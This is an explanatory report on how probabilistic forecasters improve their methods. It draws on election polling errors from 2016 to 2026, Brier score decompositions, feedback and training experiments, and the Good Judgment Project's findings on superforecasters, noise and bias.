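# How Skilled Forecasters Improve Their Methods

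## What it means to improve a forecasting method

A probabilistic forecast gives the probability of an event, such as a 70% chance of rain tomorrow or a 15% chance that a government falls before June. People who make these forecasts regularly, including meteorologists, election analysts, intelligence analysts and traders, rarely start afresh each time. They use a method, which is a repeatable procedure for turning a question into a probability. It includes the sources they read, the past cases they compare with the new one, the statistical models they run, the weight they give to each of these, and any final adjustment. A forecaster can do better by learning more about one question or by improving the procedure used for all of them. Improving the procedure is harder, and it is much harder to tell whether it has improved.

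Donald Trump's victory in the 2016 US presidential election illustrates the difference. On election day, The New York Times (2016) published a final estimate, based on state and national polls, that gave Trump a 15% chance of winning and Hillary Clinton 85%. The paper compared Clinton's chance of losing to the chance that a professional football kicker misses a 37-yard field goal.

A forecaster who gave that 85% could respond in three ways. One is to give Trump's party a better chance on the next question about American politics, because the result is evidence about American voters. Another is to change how polls enter every election forecast, for instance by assuming that polls in similar states tend to miss in the same direction, so that leads in five such states are not five separate reasons for confidence. That would change the forecaster's numbers for France and Germany the following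 year, even though nothing had happened there. The third is to change nothing, on the grounds that events with a 15% chance should happen about 15 times in 100, and this was one of those times.

When forecasters raise the Republicans' chances because of new evidence, they are making an update, which changes one or a few forecasts but not the procedure. Changing how they treat polls is a method change, because it alters the procedure and affects future forecasts on many questions. A rough test is whether the change would affect the forecast on a question nobody has asked yet. The distinction can blur, since "Midwestern polls miss Trump voters" is partly news about a country and partly a rule about polls. Still, an update needs evidence about the case, while a method change needs evidence about how the procedure performs over many cases, and one election provides very little of that.

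Andrew Smith, who directs the University of New Hampshire Survey Center, changed his method after 2016. PolitiFact reported that he called that year's polling the center's worst ever. He had not weighted it by education, which means counting some respondents more than others so that the sample has the right share of college graduates. When he applied the weights afterwards, the error disappeared, and he decided to include education from then on. This result alone is weak evidence, because he tested the correction on the same election that had suggested it. But a committee of the American Association for Public Opinion Research, the pollsters' professional body, found the same flaw in many state polls. *An Evaluation of 2016 Election Polls in the United States* (Kennedy, Blumenthal and colleagues, 2023) also offers an explanation, which is that graduates answer surveys more readily than other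 people and leaned towards Clinton in 2016.

A resolved question is one whose outcome the forecaster now knows, so the forecast can be scored. A base rate is how often an outcome occurred in a set of past cases, called the reference class. Suppose that in 100 past Senate races, the candidate with a three-point lead in the final polls lost 30 times. The 100 races are the reference class, and the leader's base rate of defeat is 30%. A forecaster takes the outside view by starting from that 30% and only then considering the candidates, the money and the scandals.

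A base rate depends on which past cases the forecaster chooses for comparison. On the morning of the November 2026 midterms, Political Wire's *The Final Forecasts* (2026) quoted G. Elliott Morris, co-founder of the polling site FiftyPlusOne, on how the Senate results would differ under two sets of past polling errors. If the polls missed as they had in the 2018 and 2022 midterms, Democrats would end up with 54 seats. If they missed as in recent presidential years, Democrats would have 50 and probably no majority. The same polls therefore pointed to different parties in control, depending on which past elections seemed comparable. Democrats finished with 56 seats, more than either estimate but closer to the midterm one, according to *Best and worst pollsters in GOP midterms bloodbath* (Stevenson, 2026).

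### The Brier score

To compare methods at all, a forecaster needs a number for how wrong a forecast was. The usual one is the Brier score, which Glenn Brier published in 1950 in a weather journal. Take the probability given, subtract 1 if the event happened or 0 if it did not, and square the result. A forecast of 70% scores (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09 if the event happens and (0.7 − 0)² = 0.49 if it does not. The score for a record is the average over its questions:

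$$B = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(p_i - o_i)^2$$

where $p_i$ is the forecast on question $i$ and $o_i$ is the outcome, 1 or 0. Lower is better. Answering 50% to everything earns exactly 0.25, whatever happens. Because of the square, confident mistakes are expensive: the 85% on Clinton scored 0.72.

The square also removes any reason to exaggerate. If an event's true chance is $q$ and the forecaster states $p$, the score to expect is

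$$q(1-p)^2 + (1-q)p^2 = (p-q)^2 + q(1-q)$$

The first term on the right is zero when the forecaster states the true chance, and any other number makes the expected score worse. The forecaster can't remove the second term. When the true chance is 85%, it is about 0.13, which a perfect forecaster would average over many such questions by scoring 0.02 on most and 0.72 on the rest. A forecaster can also learn about calibration, the agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies, from an average over many questions but not from a single score.

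### Why methods are slower to learn about than questions

When a question resolves, the forecaster learns the answer but may learn almost nothing about the method. On the morning of the 2016 election, FiveThirtyEight gave Clinton a 72% chance of winning and the Princeton Election Consortium, an academic forecasting site, gave her 99%; both figures appear in *Rethinking probabilistic prediction in the wake of the 2016 U.S. presidential election* (2017). Trump therefore had a 28% chance by FiveThirtyEight's method and 1% by the Consortium's, while the New York Times's method gave him 15%. His victory favours FiveThirtyEight's method over the Times's by 28 to 15, less than two to one, so someone with other reasons to prefer the Times's method could sensibly keep preferring it. The evidence against the Consortium's method is harder to dismiss, because the ratio is 28 to 1.

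The statistician Andrew Gelman also argues, in *Why are we making probabilistic election forecasts?* (2024), that election results can expose very bad models, such as those that gave a candidate a 99% chance of winning, but cannot rank the reasonable ones. He was replying to *Assessing the Reliability of Probabilistic US Presidential Election Forecasts May Take Decades* (Grimmer, Knox and Westwood, 2024), which estimates that evaluating forecasts would take decades to millennia. Gelman thinks this estimate is too long because it considers only who won. A forecast of the vote margin can be wrong by one point or by ten, so measuring that error gives more information per election than recording a win or a loss. *It Is Possible to Evaluate Presidential Forecasts in Less than Millennia* (Berry, 2024) is more optimistic and argues that forecasts which have survived many election cycles are probably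 informative.

Records can also look longer than they are. After the 2026 midterms, Morris (2026), in *FiftyPlusOne first among forecasters in calling 2026 U.S. House election*, scored the final forecasts of who would control the House. His own model gave the Democrats a 98% chance and scored 0.0003, where lower is better; Decision Desk HQ, an election-data company, gave them 84% and scored 0.026. Everyone on the list favoured the Democrats, who won, so the ranking matches how confident the forecasters were, and a reckless forecast of 100% would have come first. Morris also reports that his model beat Kalshi, a betting exchange, on all 95 days from the start of August, but those daily comparisons all depend on the same House result and the same Senate result. He grants that small differences in modelling could have reordered the list. His race-by-race scores are a better test, though a single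 national polling error can push hundreds of races the same way.

It can also be hard to tell which part of a method to blame for a bad forecast. In Mississippi in 2026, the Democrat Scott Colom beat Senator Cindy Hyde-Smith by about half a percentage point. Eight days earlier, Call the Map's *Mississippi Senate 2026 forecast* (2026) had given Hyde-Smith an 85% chance of winning. Decision Desk HQ gave her 91%. *How polls, forecasts got Mississippi Senate race so wrong* (Stevenson, 2026) reports that 64% of Decision Desk HQ's forecast came from fundamentals (background conditions, such as the economy and who holds the seat), 25% from prediction markets and 11% from polls. The Cook Political Report, whose analysts rely on reporting and judgment, rated the race Likely Republican. These methods were quite different but led to nearly the same answer, so the upset is evidence against all of them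 and doesn't single out any one.

A rule based on Mississippi alone would have put too much weight on polls in other states that autumn. It might have given them more than 11%, because the one public poll of the last three weeks in Mississippi had Hyde-Smith only three points ahead. *The bad news — and good news — about how the polls did* (Morris, 2026) found that polls underestimated the Democrat in Georgia by almost 10 points and missed by about 9 in Texas and North Carolina.

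Conditions can also change while forecasters correct their past errors. After 2016, pollsters learned to adjust for education. *Task Force on 2020 Pre-Election Polling* (Clinton, Agiesta and colleagues, 2022) found that of 317 late state polls with published adjustments, 92% accounted for education. The 2020 national polls still had their largest average error in 40 years, again mostly in the Democrats' favour. The polls might have done worse without weighting by education, so the error does not show that the weighting was a mistake. The task force ruled out several causes, including bad guesses about which respondents would vote. It suspected that the people who refused to take part differed from those who agreed, but could not say how, because nobody knows how the refusers voted.

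A forecaster who had learned that polls overstate support for Democrats, and who shifted every poll towards the Republicans, would have made the forecasts less accurate in 2026. Polls underestimated Democrats by 3.5 points on average, the first overall miss in that direction since 2012. Morris attributes most of the miss to the models that pollsters use to guess who will vote, which the 2020 task force had cleared of blame. Kennedy and colleagues had warned that the direction of the miss in any given election is close to a coin flip. The polls had also changed. *The 2026 Midterms Will Be Uniquely Difficult for Polls* (Dimock, 2026) describes a field crowded with cheap online surveys that anyone can join, some of them contaminated by fake respondents, including AI-driven ones.

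A good change can also show no benefit for years. *How time and pollster history affect U.S. election forecasts* (2024) compares a baseline model with an extended version on past presidential elections. In swing states, the two models had similar errors for 2012 and 2016, but the extended version did far better for 2020. Anyone who had tested it only on 2012 and 2016 would probably have dropped it as needlessly complex.

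Occasionally, one result is enough to persuade forecasters to change methods. In 1936 the *Literary Digest* polled nearly 2.5 million people and got the presidential race wrong, while George Gallup called it correctly from a small representative sample. Pollsters adopted his approach, but the case for it has weakened over time. *Forecasting* (2020), a large review of the field, reports renewed interest in non-representative samples because representative ones now need so much correction after the data are collected.

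### Where better evidence comes from

Presidential elections are about the worst place to learn which methods work. Three other settings offer more cases or better control.

Forecasting tournaments put the same questions to many people and score the answers. The best known is the contest that IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence community, ran from 2011 to 2015. Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues (2014) describe its first two years in *Forecasting Tournaments*. Five research teams, each free to use any method, gave probabilities on more than 200 questions, from oil prices to clashes in the East China Sea, and the lowest Brier score won. Tetlock and Mellers's team, the Good Judgment Project, came first, and its best combined forecasts scored 60% better than the plain average of its untrained volunteers working alone. The project is valuable as evidence because it randomly assigned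 volunteers to different conditions, such as with or without training, alone or in a team, so when one group scored better, the likely reason was a difference in method rather than talent. *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* reports gains from training, teamwork and putting the top 2% of performers together. The questions looked only months to a year ahead, as AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project* points out, so the findings may not carry over to longer horizons.

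In a prediction market, people trade contracts that pay a fixed sum, such as one dollar, if an event happens. A price of 76 cents then works as a forecast of 76%. Before the 2026 vote, that was the Democrats' chance of winning the Senate on the exchange Polymarket. Traders lose money on bad forecasts and get feedback on each contract. Markets can be very accurate shortly before the event. The New York Times compared forecasters after the midterms, and according to Morris (2026), in *The New York Times finds FiftyPlusOne was the most accurate forecaster*, the markets beat his model on individual races only in the final days, though he has an obvious interest in that comparison. The larger drawback of markets for studying methods is that a price comes without the reasoning that produced it.

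Weather services have the easiest conditions for improving a forecasting method. A service that issues a daily chance of rain for 100 towns makes 36,500 forecasts a year, all of the same kind, and observes each outcome within a day or so. Neighbouring towns often get rain on the same days, so these are not 36,500 independent tests, but they still provide plenty of evidence. Services also archive their observations, so they can test a revised model on past years before issuing forecasts with it. Tetlock and colleagues use weather forecasters as the standard for good judgment and note that the Good Judgment Project's volunteers were about as free of overconfidence.

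| Setting | Speed of feedback | Similar cases | Record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tournaments | Mostly months | Hundreds of questions on unlike subjects | Each forecast, with its author, date and experimental condition |
| Prediction markets | Hours to years, depending on the contract | Many contracts, often tied to the same event | Prices and trades, without reasons |
| Weather services | Hours to days | Thousands a year, of a few kinds | Forecasts and matching observations, often over decades |

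Most people who forecast politics, business or technology work in conditions closer to the tournament row, but without random assignment. Their work has a natural order, which starts with scoring a batch of resolved questions and reviewing the errors to find which part of the procedure produced them. They then revise that part, often by choosing a different reference class, and combine the revised method with others that fail in different ways. They test the result on questions that played no part in the revision before letting it change their forecasts.

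## Learning from scores, feedback and training

A forecaster who averages a Brier score of 0.16 over 100 resolved questions has done better than answering 50% every time, which would score 0.25, but can't tell from the average alone what to change. The probabilities may have been too high, the information behind them may have been poor, or the questions may have been hard. In 1973 the meteorologist Allan Murphy published a way to split the score that separates these explanations.

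### Splitting the Brier score

The forecaster starts by grouping the forecasts by probability, with all the 20% forecasts in one group, all the 30% forecasts in another, and so on. The score is then

$$B = \underbrace{\frac{1}{N}\sum_k n_k(f_k-\bar{o}_k)^2}_{\text{calibration error}} - \underbrace{\frac{1}{N}\sum_k n_k(\bar{o}_k-\bar{o})^2}_{\text{discrimination}} + \underbrace{\bar{o}(1-\bar{o})}_{\text{uncertainty}}$$

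where $n_k$ is the number of forecasts in group $k$, $f_k$ is the probability that the forecaster gave them, $\bar{o}_k$ is the share of events in that group that happened, and $\bar{o}$ is the share that happened overall. Murphy called discrimination "resolution". It enters with a minus sign because more of it lowers the score.

Suppose the forecaster gave 50 events a 20% chance and the other 50 an 80% chance. If 5 events in the first group and 35 in the second happened, then 40 of the 100 happened overall.

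$$\text{calibration error} = 0.5(0.2-0.1)^2 + 0.5(0.8-0.7)^2 = 0.01$$

$$\text{discrimination} = 0.5(0.1-0.4)^2 + 0.5(0.7-0.4)^2 = 0.09$$

$$\text{uncertainty} = 0.4 \times 0.6 = 0.24$$

$$B = 0.01 - 0.09 + 0.24 = 0.16$$

In both groups, events happened ten points less often than the forecaster said, so this person generally expects too much to happen. Overconfidence would look different: the 20% events would happen more than 20% of the time and the 80% events less than 80%. The forecaster can correct either fault without learning anything about the questions. Here, saying 10% instead of 20% and 70% instead of 80% removes the calibration error and lowers the score to 0.15. (AI forecasting systems often include an automatic correction of this kind.)

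To get below 0.15, the forecaster has to sort the questions better, which requires something new, such as another source, a better model or more knowledge of the subject. Suppose a new source lets the forecaster split the 50 likelier questions into a group of 30, where 27 of the events happen, and a group of 20, where 8 happen. The forecaster can now give 90% for the first group and 40% for the second, instead of 70% for all 50. Discrimination rises from 0.09 to 0.12, and the score falls from 0.15 to 0.12. In this example the new source lowers the score three times as much as the correction did, though such a source is presumably harder to find.

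Uncertainty depends on the questions, not the forecaster. It is highest when half the events happen. Rain is harder to forecast in Philadelphia than in Tucson, for example, because Tucson's weather varies less. That is a good reason to compare two methods only on the same questions.

A forecaster can be well calibrated with no ability to discriminate between outcomes. Stone and Opel (2000), in *Training to Improve Calibration and Discrimination*, borrow the example of a doctor who gives every unborn child a 50% chance of being a boy. The doctor is almost perfectly calibrated because about half of the children are boys, but these forecasts don't help parents predict whether their child will be a boy or a girl.

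A small record can also show faults that aren't there. Even if the forecaster's 20% forecasts were perfectly calibrated, there would be about a 1 in 20 chance that 5 or fewer of the 50 events happened. Luck alone gives a perfectly calibrated forecaster an average calibration error of about 0.003 with 50 forecasts in each group, and about 0.03 with 5. The second figure is three times the error in the example. Chance also inflates measured discrimination when the groups are small. Someone with 100 resolved questions should therefore sort them into a few wide groups and distrust a calibration chart with 20 points on it.

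### What feedback changes

Psychologists call it outcome feedback when people are told only how each question turned out. Also showing them how accurate their probabilities were makes a considerable difference.

Stone and Opel describe one of the most intensive experiments, which Sarah Lichtenstein and Baruch Fischhoff published in 1980. Participants completed 11 sessions of 200 general-knowledge questions, choosing between two answers and giving the probability that their choice was right. After each session they received a calibration chart and several scores, and discussed them with an experimenter for five to ten minutes. Their calibration clearly improved, and nearly all of the improvement came from the feedback after the first session. Discrimination did not improve, which makes sense because a calibration chart contains no facts about the next question.

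Feedback might work differently for forecasts than for general-knowledge questions, which already have answers. Benson and Önkal (1992), in *The effects of feedback and training on the performance of probability forecasters*, tested several kinds of feedback on forecasts of college football games. Participants made 55 forecasts in each of four sessions and received feedback before the last three. One group got only the outcomes. The others got feedback on calibration, on discrimination, or on the covariance decomposition of their score, which separates general bias from erratic variation. Only calibration feedback clearly helped. It improved calibration and reduced the tendency to give probabilities that were too high, but the gain came in a single step between the second and third sessions. Outcome feedback had very little effect, and the other two kinds did not do much better.

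The improvement came one round later than in Lichtenstein and Fischhoff's experiment, perhaps because a calibration chart based on only 55 forecasts is noisy. The measured gain may also slightly overstate the real one, because people who received calibration feedback began to use fewer different probabilities. This sorted their forecasts into fewer, larger groups, which reduces the calibration error that arises by chance. Another weakness is that every group received some feedback, as Niu and Harvey (2022) note in *Outcome feedback reduces over-forecasting of inflation and overconfidence in forecasts*. Overconfidence fell in the outcome-only group while its Brier score got worse, but without a no-feedback group for comparison, nobody can say whether the feedback caused either change.

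Evidence from working forecasters is rarer. Murphy and Daan (1984), in *Impacts of feedback and experience on the quality of subjective probability forecasts*, compared the first and second years of an experiment with Dutch weather forecasters at Zierikzee, who received feedback on their first-year forecasts. Önkal and Muradoğlu (1995), in *Effects of feedback on probabilistic forecasts of stock prices*, cite it as a field study in which calibration feedback worked. This is encouraging because the forecasters were professionals doing their normal job, but they also had an extra year of experience by the second year, and comparing the two years cannot separate the effect of that experience from the effect of feedback.

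Stone and Opel's experiment is the clearest test of whether calibration and discrimination have to be improved in different ways. They showed 84 students slides of artworks and asked them to estimate the probability that each work came from the later of two periods. Between two rounds of 100 slides, some students saw their own calibration chart and got advice on it, some attended a half-hour lecture on art history, and the rest did an unrelated task.

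On the hard slides, the gap between confidence and accuracy fell from 19 points to 11 among students who saw their charts, and from 19 to 17 among untrained students. The chart did not improve discrimination. The lecture raised discrimination from 0.054 to 0.092 and correct answers from 57% to 71%, but it did not reduce overconfidence. On the easy slides, it increased overconfidence from 4 points to 11, apparently because the students overestimated how much they had learned. Similarly, a month of reading about Iran could improve a forecaster's forecasts but make the stated probabilities less trustworthy, at least until the forecaster checks them against outcomes.

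The students with charts improved mainly by avoiding 0% and 100%. That is a useful habit, but a shallow one.

Önkal and Muradoğlu's experiment shows how little such a habit may help on difficult questions. For four weeks, 68 business students in Turkey forecast the weekly price changes of 34 stocks on the Istanbul exchange, dividing their probability among six ranges. Calibration improved in every group, including the one that saw only closing prices. But good calibration was also easier to achieve in the last week. An imaginary forecaster who gave each range one chance in six every week, and so learned nothing, would have seen their calibration error fall from 0.079 to 0.057.

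The median student with calibration feedback improved more than that, from 0.078 to 0.029. The overall score runs higher than the ordinary Brier score when there are six ranges. On that score, this group's median improved from 0.887 to 0.818, which is barely better than the imaginary forecaster's 0.833 and slightly worse than the 0.811 anyone could have scored by copying the previous week's frequencies. The medians of the other two groups did not beat the imaginary forecaster.

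Feedback can also do harm. Niu and Harvey gave people real inflation figures from 20 unnamed countries and asked them to forecast the next ones. In one experiment, some participants learned the actual figure after every forecast and others never did. Most people expect too much inflation, and feedback reduced both this bias and their overconfidence. The benefit lasted after the feedback stopped, so people had learned something rather than just trying harder while being checked. Yet their overall error hardly changed, because feedback after every forecast also made their answers more erratic, which cancelled the gain from the lower bias. In a second experiment, giving feedback more often did not help more.

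A likely explanation is that each outcome depends partly on luck, so adjusting after every one means partly adjusting to luck. These experiments suggest that forecasters are better off checking their calibration over a large batch of questions, making one correction, and keeping it unchanged for a while.

### Training, teams and top performers

The Good Judgment Project tried to change how forecasters reach a probability, whereas a calibration chart helps them adjust the final number. In the first year of the tournament, the project randomly assigned almost 1,600 volunteers to nine conditions, which combined three training options with three ways of working. Some volunteers had no training. Others had scenario training, which taught them to imagine more possible futures and to check that their probabilities were consistent, or probability training, which covered reference classes, averaging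 several estimates, and common errors such as overconfidence. Each course took about 45 minutes. Volunteers worked alone, alone but able to see other people's forecasts, or in teams of up to 25 who discussed the questions online.

According to *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament*, both courses improved accuracy, and probability training helped more. Teams beat people who could only see others' forecasts, who in turn beat people working alone. Teams also had extra instruction in challenging each other and explaining their reasoning, so their advantage did not come purely from working together.

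In the second year, the project kept probability training and teams, and placed the first year's 60 best performers, the original superforecasters, in five elite teams. The table gives average scores at different stages while a question was open. The project added the squared error for "it happens" to the squared error for "it doesn't", so on a yes-or-no question its scores are twice the Brier scores used elsewhere in this report, and a forecast of 50% scores 0.50.

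| Second-year group | First week | Middle two weeks | Last week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.07 |
| Individuals, no training | 0.46 | 0.39 | 0.26 |
| Individuals, probability training | 0.42 | 0.36 | 0.24 |
| Teams, no training | 0.38 | 0.32 | 0.16 |
| Teams, probability training | 0.40 | 0.28 | 0.16 |

Superforecasters were about as accurate in a question's first week as untrained individuals were in its last. Ordinary teams had their largest advantage near the end, after members had had time to find and share news. Training helped people working alone at every stage, but helped teams only in the middle weeks.

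Training and teamwork still predicted better scores when the project's researchers controlled for the date of the first forecast and the number of forecasts per question. They added these controls because trained people and teams might have forecast later or updated more often, and so known more when they gave their numbers. Training and teamwork also improved both calibration and discrimination, whereas the calibration charts and the art lecture each improved only one.

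In the calibration results, forecasters who said 100% in the first fifth of a question's life were right only about 70% of the time, compared with about 90% in the last fifth. Many of them had given an early, certain answer and never gone back to it. A reminder to revisit old forecasts may do more to correct this habit than another lesson on probability.

The elite teams' scores are weaker evidence for grouping top performers than they appear. These "superforecasters" had real skill, because they didn't slip back towards the average in their second year, as they should have if their first-year success had been mostly luck. But the project put all of them in elite teams and kept none back for comparison, so it is unclear how much the teams added. The superforecasters also worked much harder, making 7.8 forecasts per question against 1.6 in ordinary teams. Their title and teammates may have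 motivated them, or they might have worked hard anywhere.

None of these methods worked every time. In September 2011 the project asked whether a confrontation in the South or East China Sea would kill a civilian by the end of the year. The best forecasters started near the base rate of 20% and lowered their forecasts as the months passed. In December a Chinese fisherman stabbed a South Korean coast guard officer to death. Trained teams scored 1.44 on the question, worse than the 1.31 of untrained individuals, because they had given such a death a lower probability, which was the more sensible forecast at the time.

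### Four years of training

Chang, Chen and colleagues (2016), in *Developing expert political judgment*, followed the training through all four years of the tournament. Compared with untrained individuals, trained ones scored 10% or 11% better in the first year, depending on the course, then 12%, 6% and 7% better in the next three. These gains were modest, but the training never took more than an hour, and its benefits lasted for the eight to ten months of each tournament year. The gains also appeared on four different sets of questions, which makes a lucky match between the training and the questions unlikely.

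The course changed, and by the third year the project was teaching ten pieces of advice under the acronym CHAMPS KNOW. The first six concern probability and the last four concern politics.

| Letter | Advice |
|---|---|
| C | Use base rates from comparison classes (the course's name for reference classes) |
| H | Hunt for the right information |
| A | Adjust forecasts when new evidence justifies it |
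| M | Use mathematical and statistical models |
| P | Hold post-mortems on resolved forecasts |
| S | Select questions where you have an advantage (in the fourth year, decide how much effort each question deserves) |
| K | Know who holds power and what they want |
| N | Learn the norms and procedures of the institutions involved |
| O | Consider other people's perspectives |
| W | Allow for wildcards, such as accidents and shocks |

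The gains were smaller after the course grew, but the questions and many of the volunteers had also changed, so the drop doesn't prove that the political half was useless. The researchers designed the training to win a tournament and taught it as a package, so the randomized comparison shows that the package worked, but not which parts helped. Using comparison classes was associated with better scores, but forecasters chose when to use them, so the comparison classes may not have caused the better scores.

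### Does practice help?

Chang and colleagues also found that people who made more forecasts per question were more accurate, even after allowing for training and for scores on tests of reasoning and numeracy. They call this targeted practice, but people chose how often to return to a question, so the finding does not establish that repetition built skill.

That choice could produce the same pattern without any learning, because keen people may be both more careful and more likely to come back. Updating also improves a score directly. The project averaged each person's score over all the days a question was open, so someone who updates a forecast after the news changes scores better on the later days because they have better information, even if they have not become a better forecaster.

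The results for returning volunteers make the learning explanation look even weaker. If practice built lasting skill, people with a year or more of experience should have beaten newcomers in the same condition, but they did not do so significantly in any year. Among untrained people in the second year, newcomers and veterans had the same average score, 0.39. In the third year, the untrained veterans did slightly worse, scoring 0.36 against the newcomers' 0.33. The project had moved its top 2% to the elite teams, which would have made the veterans' average slightly worse. But the remaining veterans had chosen to return, and that self-selection should have helped them.

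Training may have helped partly by leading forecasters to update more often. In the third year, trained forecasters made 4.3 forecasts per question and untrained ones made 1.9. Chang and colleagues conclude that this practice accounted for part of the training effect in three of the four years, although their test of that indirect effect was significant in only two. Training, practice and test scores together explained 10% to 20% of the differences in accuracy between people, so most of the differences came from other factors or luck.

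The safest conclusion is that returning to questions improves the forecasts on those questions. Testing whether it also makes people better at forecasting would take an experiment that randomly assigns some people to update often and others to leave their forecasts unchanged, then gives both groups new questions under the same rules.

### Bias, information and noise

Murphy's split shows where a record loses points, but not always why. Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues (2021) proposed a different split, the BIN model, in *Bias, Information, Noise* to find out how the project's methods had worked, and illustrated it with the example of a coin.

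A researcher flips a fair coin twice and asks for the probability of two heads. Without further information, the right answer is 25%, which has an expected Brier score of 0.19. A forecaster who learns the result of the first flip will say 0% after tails and 50% after heads, and this information improves the expected score to 0.125. A forecaster who wrongly thinks the coin lands heads 60% of the time will always say 36%, which is too high, and this bias worsens the expected score to 0.20. Another forecaster mistakes the result of an unrelated flip for that of the first one, and also says 0% after tails and 50% after heads. These answers correctly average 25%, but they vary independently of the actual first flip, and this noise worsens the expected score to 0.25.

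For real questions, the model assumes that all the evidence for and against an event adds up to a hidden quantity, $Z^*$, and that the event happens if $Z^*$ is above zero. The forecaster has an imperfect reading of it, $Z_0$. Then

$$\text{bias} = E[Z_0] - E[Z^*]$$

$$\text{information} = \mathrm{Cov}(Z_0, Z^*)$$

$$\text{noise} = \mathrm{Var}(Z_0) - \mathrm{Cov}(Z_0, Z^*)$$

Bias is how far the readings are too high or too low on average, information is how much they vary with the truth, and noise is the remaining variation. Separating the three requires many questions, so that the average forecast can show the bias and the link between forecasts and outcomes can distinguish information from noise. The model also assumes that forecasters do not know about their own bias and noise, since otherwise they would have corrected for them.

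Satopää and colleagues reworded the questions so that "yes" always meant a change from the status quo, which gave bias a consistent meaning. Change happened about 19% of the time, and ordinary forecasters expected it too often. The researchers then compared the groups' forecasts from 30 days before each question resolved. The table shows how much of the comparison group's Brier score each improvement removed.

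| Comparison | Less bias | More information | Less noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training, for individuals | 0.8% | 0.0% | 6.2% |
| Training, for teams | 0.9% | 1.3% | 10.0% |
| Working in teams, for untrained people | 3.7% | 2.0% | 8.3% |
| Working in teams, for trained people | 6.0% | 3.8% | 8.1% |
| Superforecasters against trained teams | 10.0% | 6.4% | 16.9% |

Noise reduction was the largest part of every improvement, and nearly all of the improvement in individuals who received training. This surprised the researchers, some of whom had designed the training to reduce bias. Teams improved on noise, bias and information. Superforecasters also did better on all three, but that comparison is between selected people and ordinary forecasters, not the result of an experiment.

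This result is compatible with the finding that training improved discrimination, because removing noise can improve both discrimination and calibration without adding information. In the coin example, suppose a forecaster hears two results, one from the real first flip and one from an unrelated flip, and believes both. The forecaster says 100% after two heads and 0% otherwise. The event happens half the time after a 100% forecast and one time in six after a 0% forecast. This forecaster has as much real information as someone who heard only the first flip, but the noise lowers discrimination from 0.063 to 0.021 and raises the calibration error from zero to 0.083. Judged by Murphy's split, the forecaster therefore looks both ignorant and overconfident.

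Training may have given people a better method, or it may have made them more consistent in the method they already had. The table seems to support the second explanation, but "noise" in this model covers more than inconsistency. It includes overconfidence. If someone regularly says 95% when 80% would be right and 5% when 20% would be right, the model counts the excess as noise, not bias. The main version of the model also gives each group only one figure for bias, so if one member always guesses too high and another always too low, their errors cancel in that figure and count as noise, even though both people are consistent.

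A better method could also reduce noise by making people more consistent. People who start from their own impressions of a crisis will begin in different places. If they all start from the same base rate, their answers will be closer together and vary less from question to question. Satopää and colleagues offer this explanation but warn that it is easy to come up with in hindsight. Still, the most plausible reading is that people learned a procedure that kept their answers steadier. There is no sign that those working alone learned to get more out of the news.

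Forecasters who copy the habits of people at the top of a leaderboard could also end up copying their gambles. In the last ten days or so before a question closed, superforecasters became more biased than ordinary trained teams because they pushed their forecasts too close to zero. Satopää and colleagues suspect that the superforecasters were trying to come first. Someone who believes an event has a 5% chance but says 0.5% will usually score slightly better and occasionally score much worse. This makes their score worse on average, but a competitor who cares only about winning may accept that.

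Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues found in *Decomposing the Effects of Crowd-Wisdom Aggregators* that simple averaging of many people's forecasts works almost entirely by reducing noise. Training also helps individuals mostly by reducing noise, so the two benefits probably overlap. Someone who forecasts alone has no crowd to cancel their errors and has the most to gain from an hour of training. An organisation that already averages dozens of forecasts may gain less than 6% to 12% from training and might do better to look for new information.

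## Reviewing past forecasts without learning the wrong lesson

Forecasters can tell from a score that their 85% forecasts come true too rarely, but not whether the cause was a badly chosen base rate, an unread news story or a habit of dismissing awkward evidence. To find the cause, they hold post-mortems, which are reviews of resolved forecasts to see where the method worked or failed. But reviewers already know the outcome, and almost any outcome looks explicable afterwards, so they can easily become confident in a new rule that makes later forecasts worse.

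### Keeping notes to review

Forecasters have to do much of the work of reviewing a forecast before the question resolves. In *Predicting the Past*, Gill, Trachtenberg and colleagues (2025) suggest that before historians read a newly opened archive, they write down what they expect it to contain, how confident they are and why. Otherwise, they can persuade themselves that the archive confirms what they always thought. Forecasters who submit a probability have already recorded their expectation and confidence, but it is easier to skip recording their reasons and the alternatives they considered and rejected.

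Suppose a forecaster gives an 85% chance that a central bank will cut interest rates by the end of June. They note that inflation has fallen for five months and that the bank cut rates in 8 of 10 similar periods. They also note that the forecast is most likely to fail because the bank waits for the July wage figures, and they give this a 10% chance. The bank does wait. If the forecaster relied on memory, they might conclude that they had forgotten about wages and resolve to check wage data in future. Their notes show that they considered wages and judged a delay unlikely. They either gave the delay too low a probability or had bad luck, so a rule about checking wage data would not help.

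The same notes let a reviewer sort errors by cause.

| Fault | What the reviewer finds | Change to consider |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong base rate | The past cases differed from this one in a way that was visible at the time | Choose reference classes differently |
| Missed information | A source had the relevant fact before the forecast, but the forecaster hadn't read it | Add the source or search for longer |
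| Misread question | The forecast answered a slightly different question from the one that counted | Reread the exact wording before submitting |
| Poor weighting | The forecaster had the facts but let one of them count for too much or too little | Fix the weights in advance |
| Bad luck | None of the above, and the probability still looks reasonable | None |

It is hard to tell from a single case which of the last two rows applies. A forecaster who wants an excuse will blame every miss on bad luck, while a conscientious one may never blame luck. Judging which is closer to the truth requires a larger batch of forecasts.

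### How much a miss can teach

A well-calibrated forecaster who says 85% is wrong 15% of the time. An overconfident one, whose 85% forecasts come true only 65% of the time, is wrong 35% of the time. The wrong forecast about interest rates is therefore a little over twice as likely to come from the overconfident forecaster, if both were equally likely beforehand, which is too weak as evidence to justify changing methods. The 65% is realistic, since psychologist Philip Tetlock, who co-led the Good Judgment Project, says in *Fireside Chat with Philip Tetlock* that when experts in his earlier studies were 85% confident, they were right roughly 65% or 70% of the time.

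Now suppose the forecaster has given 85% on forty questions, and 26 of the events happened. Good calibration would have meant about 34. The standard error, which is the typical size of the chance variation in the share that comes true, is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.85 \times 0.15}{40}} \approx 0.056$$

The actual share was 65%, which is 20 points, or about 3.5 standard errors, below the expected 85%. A calibrated forecaster would do this badly in about one of every 700 batches of forty forecasts, so overconfidence is a much better explanation than luck.

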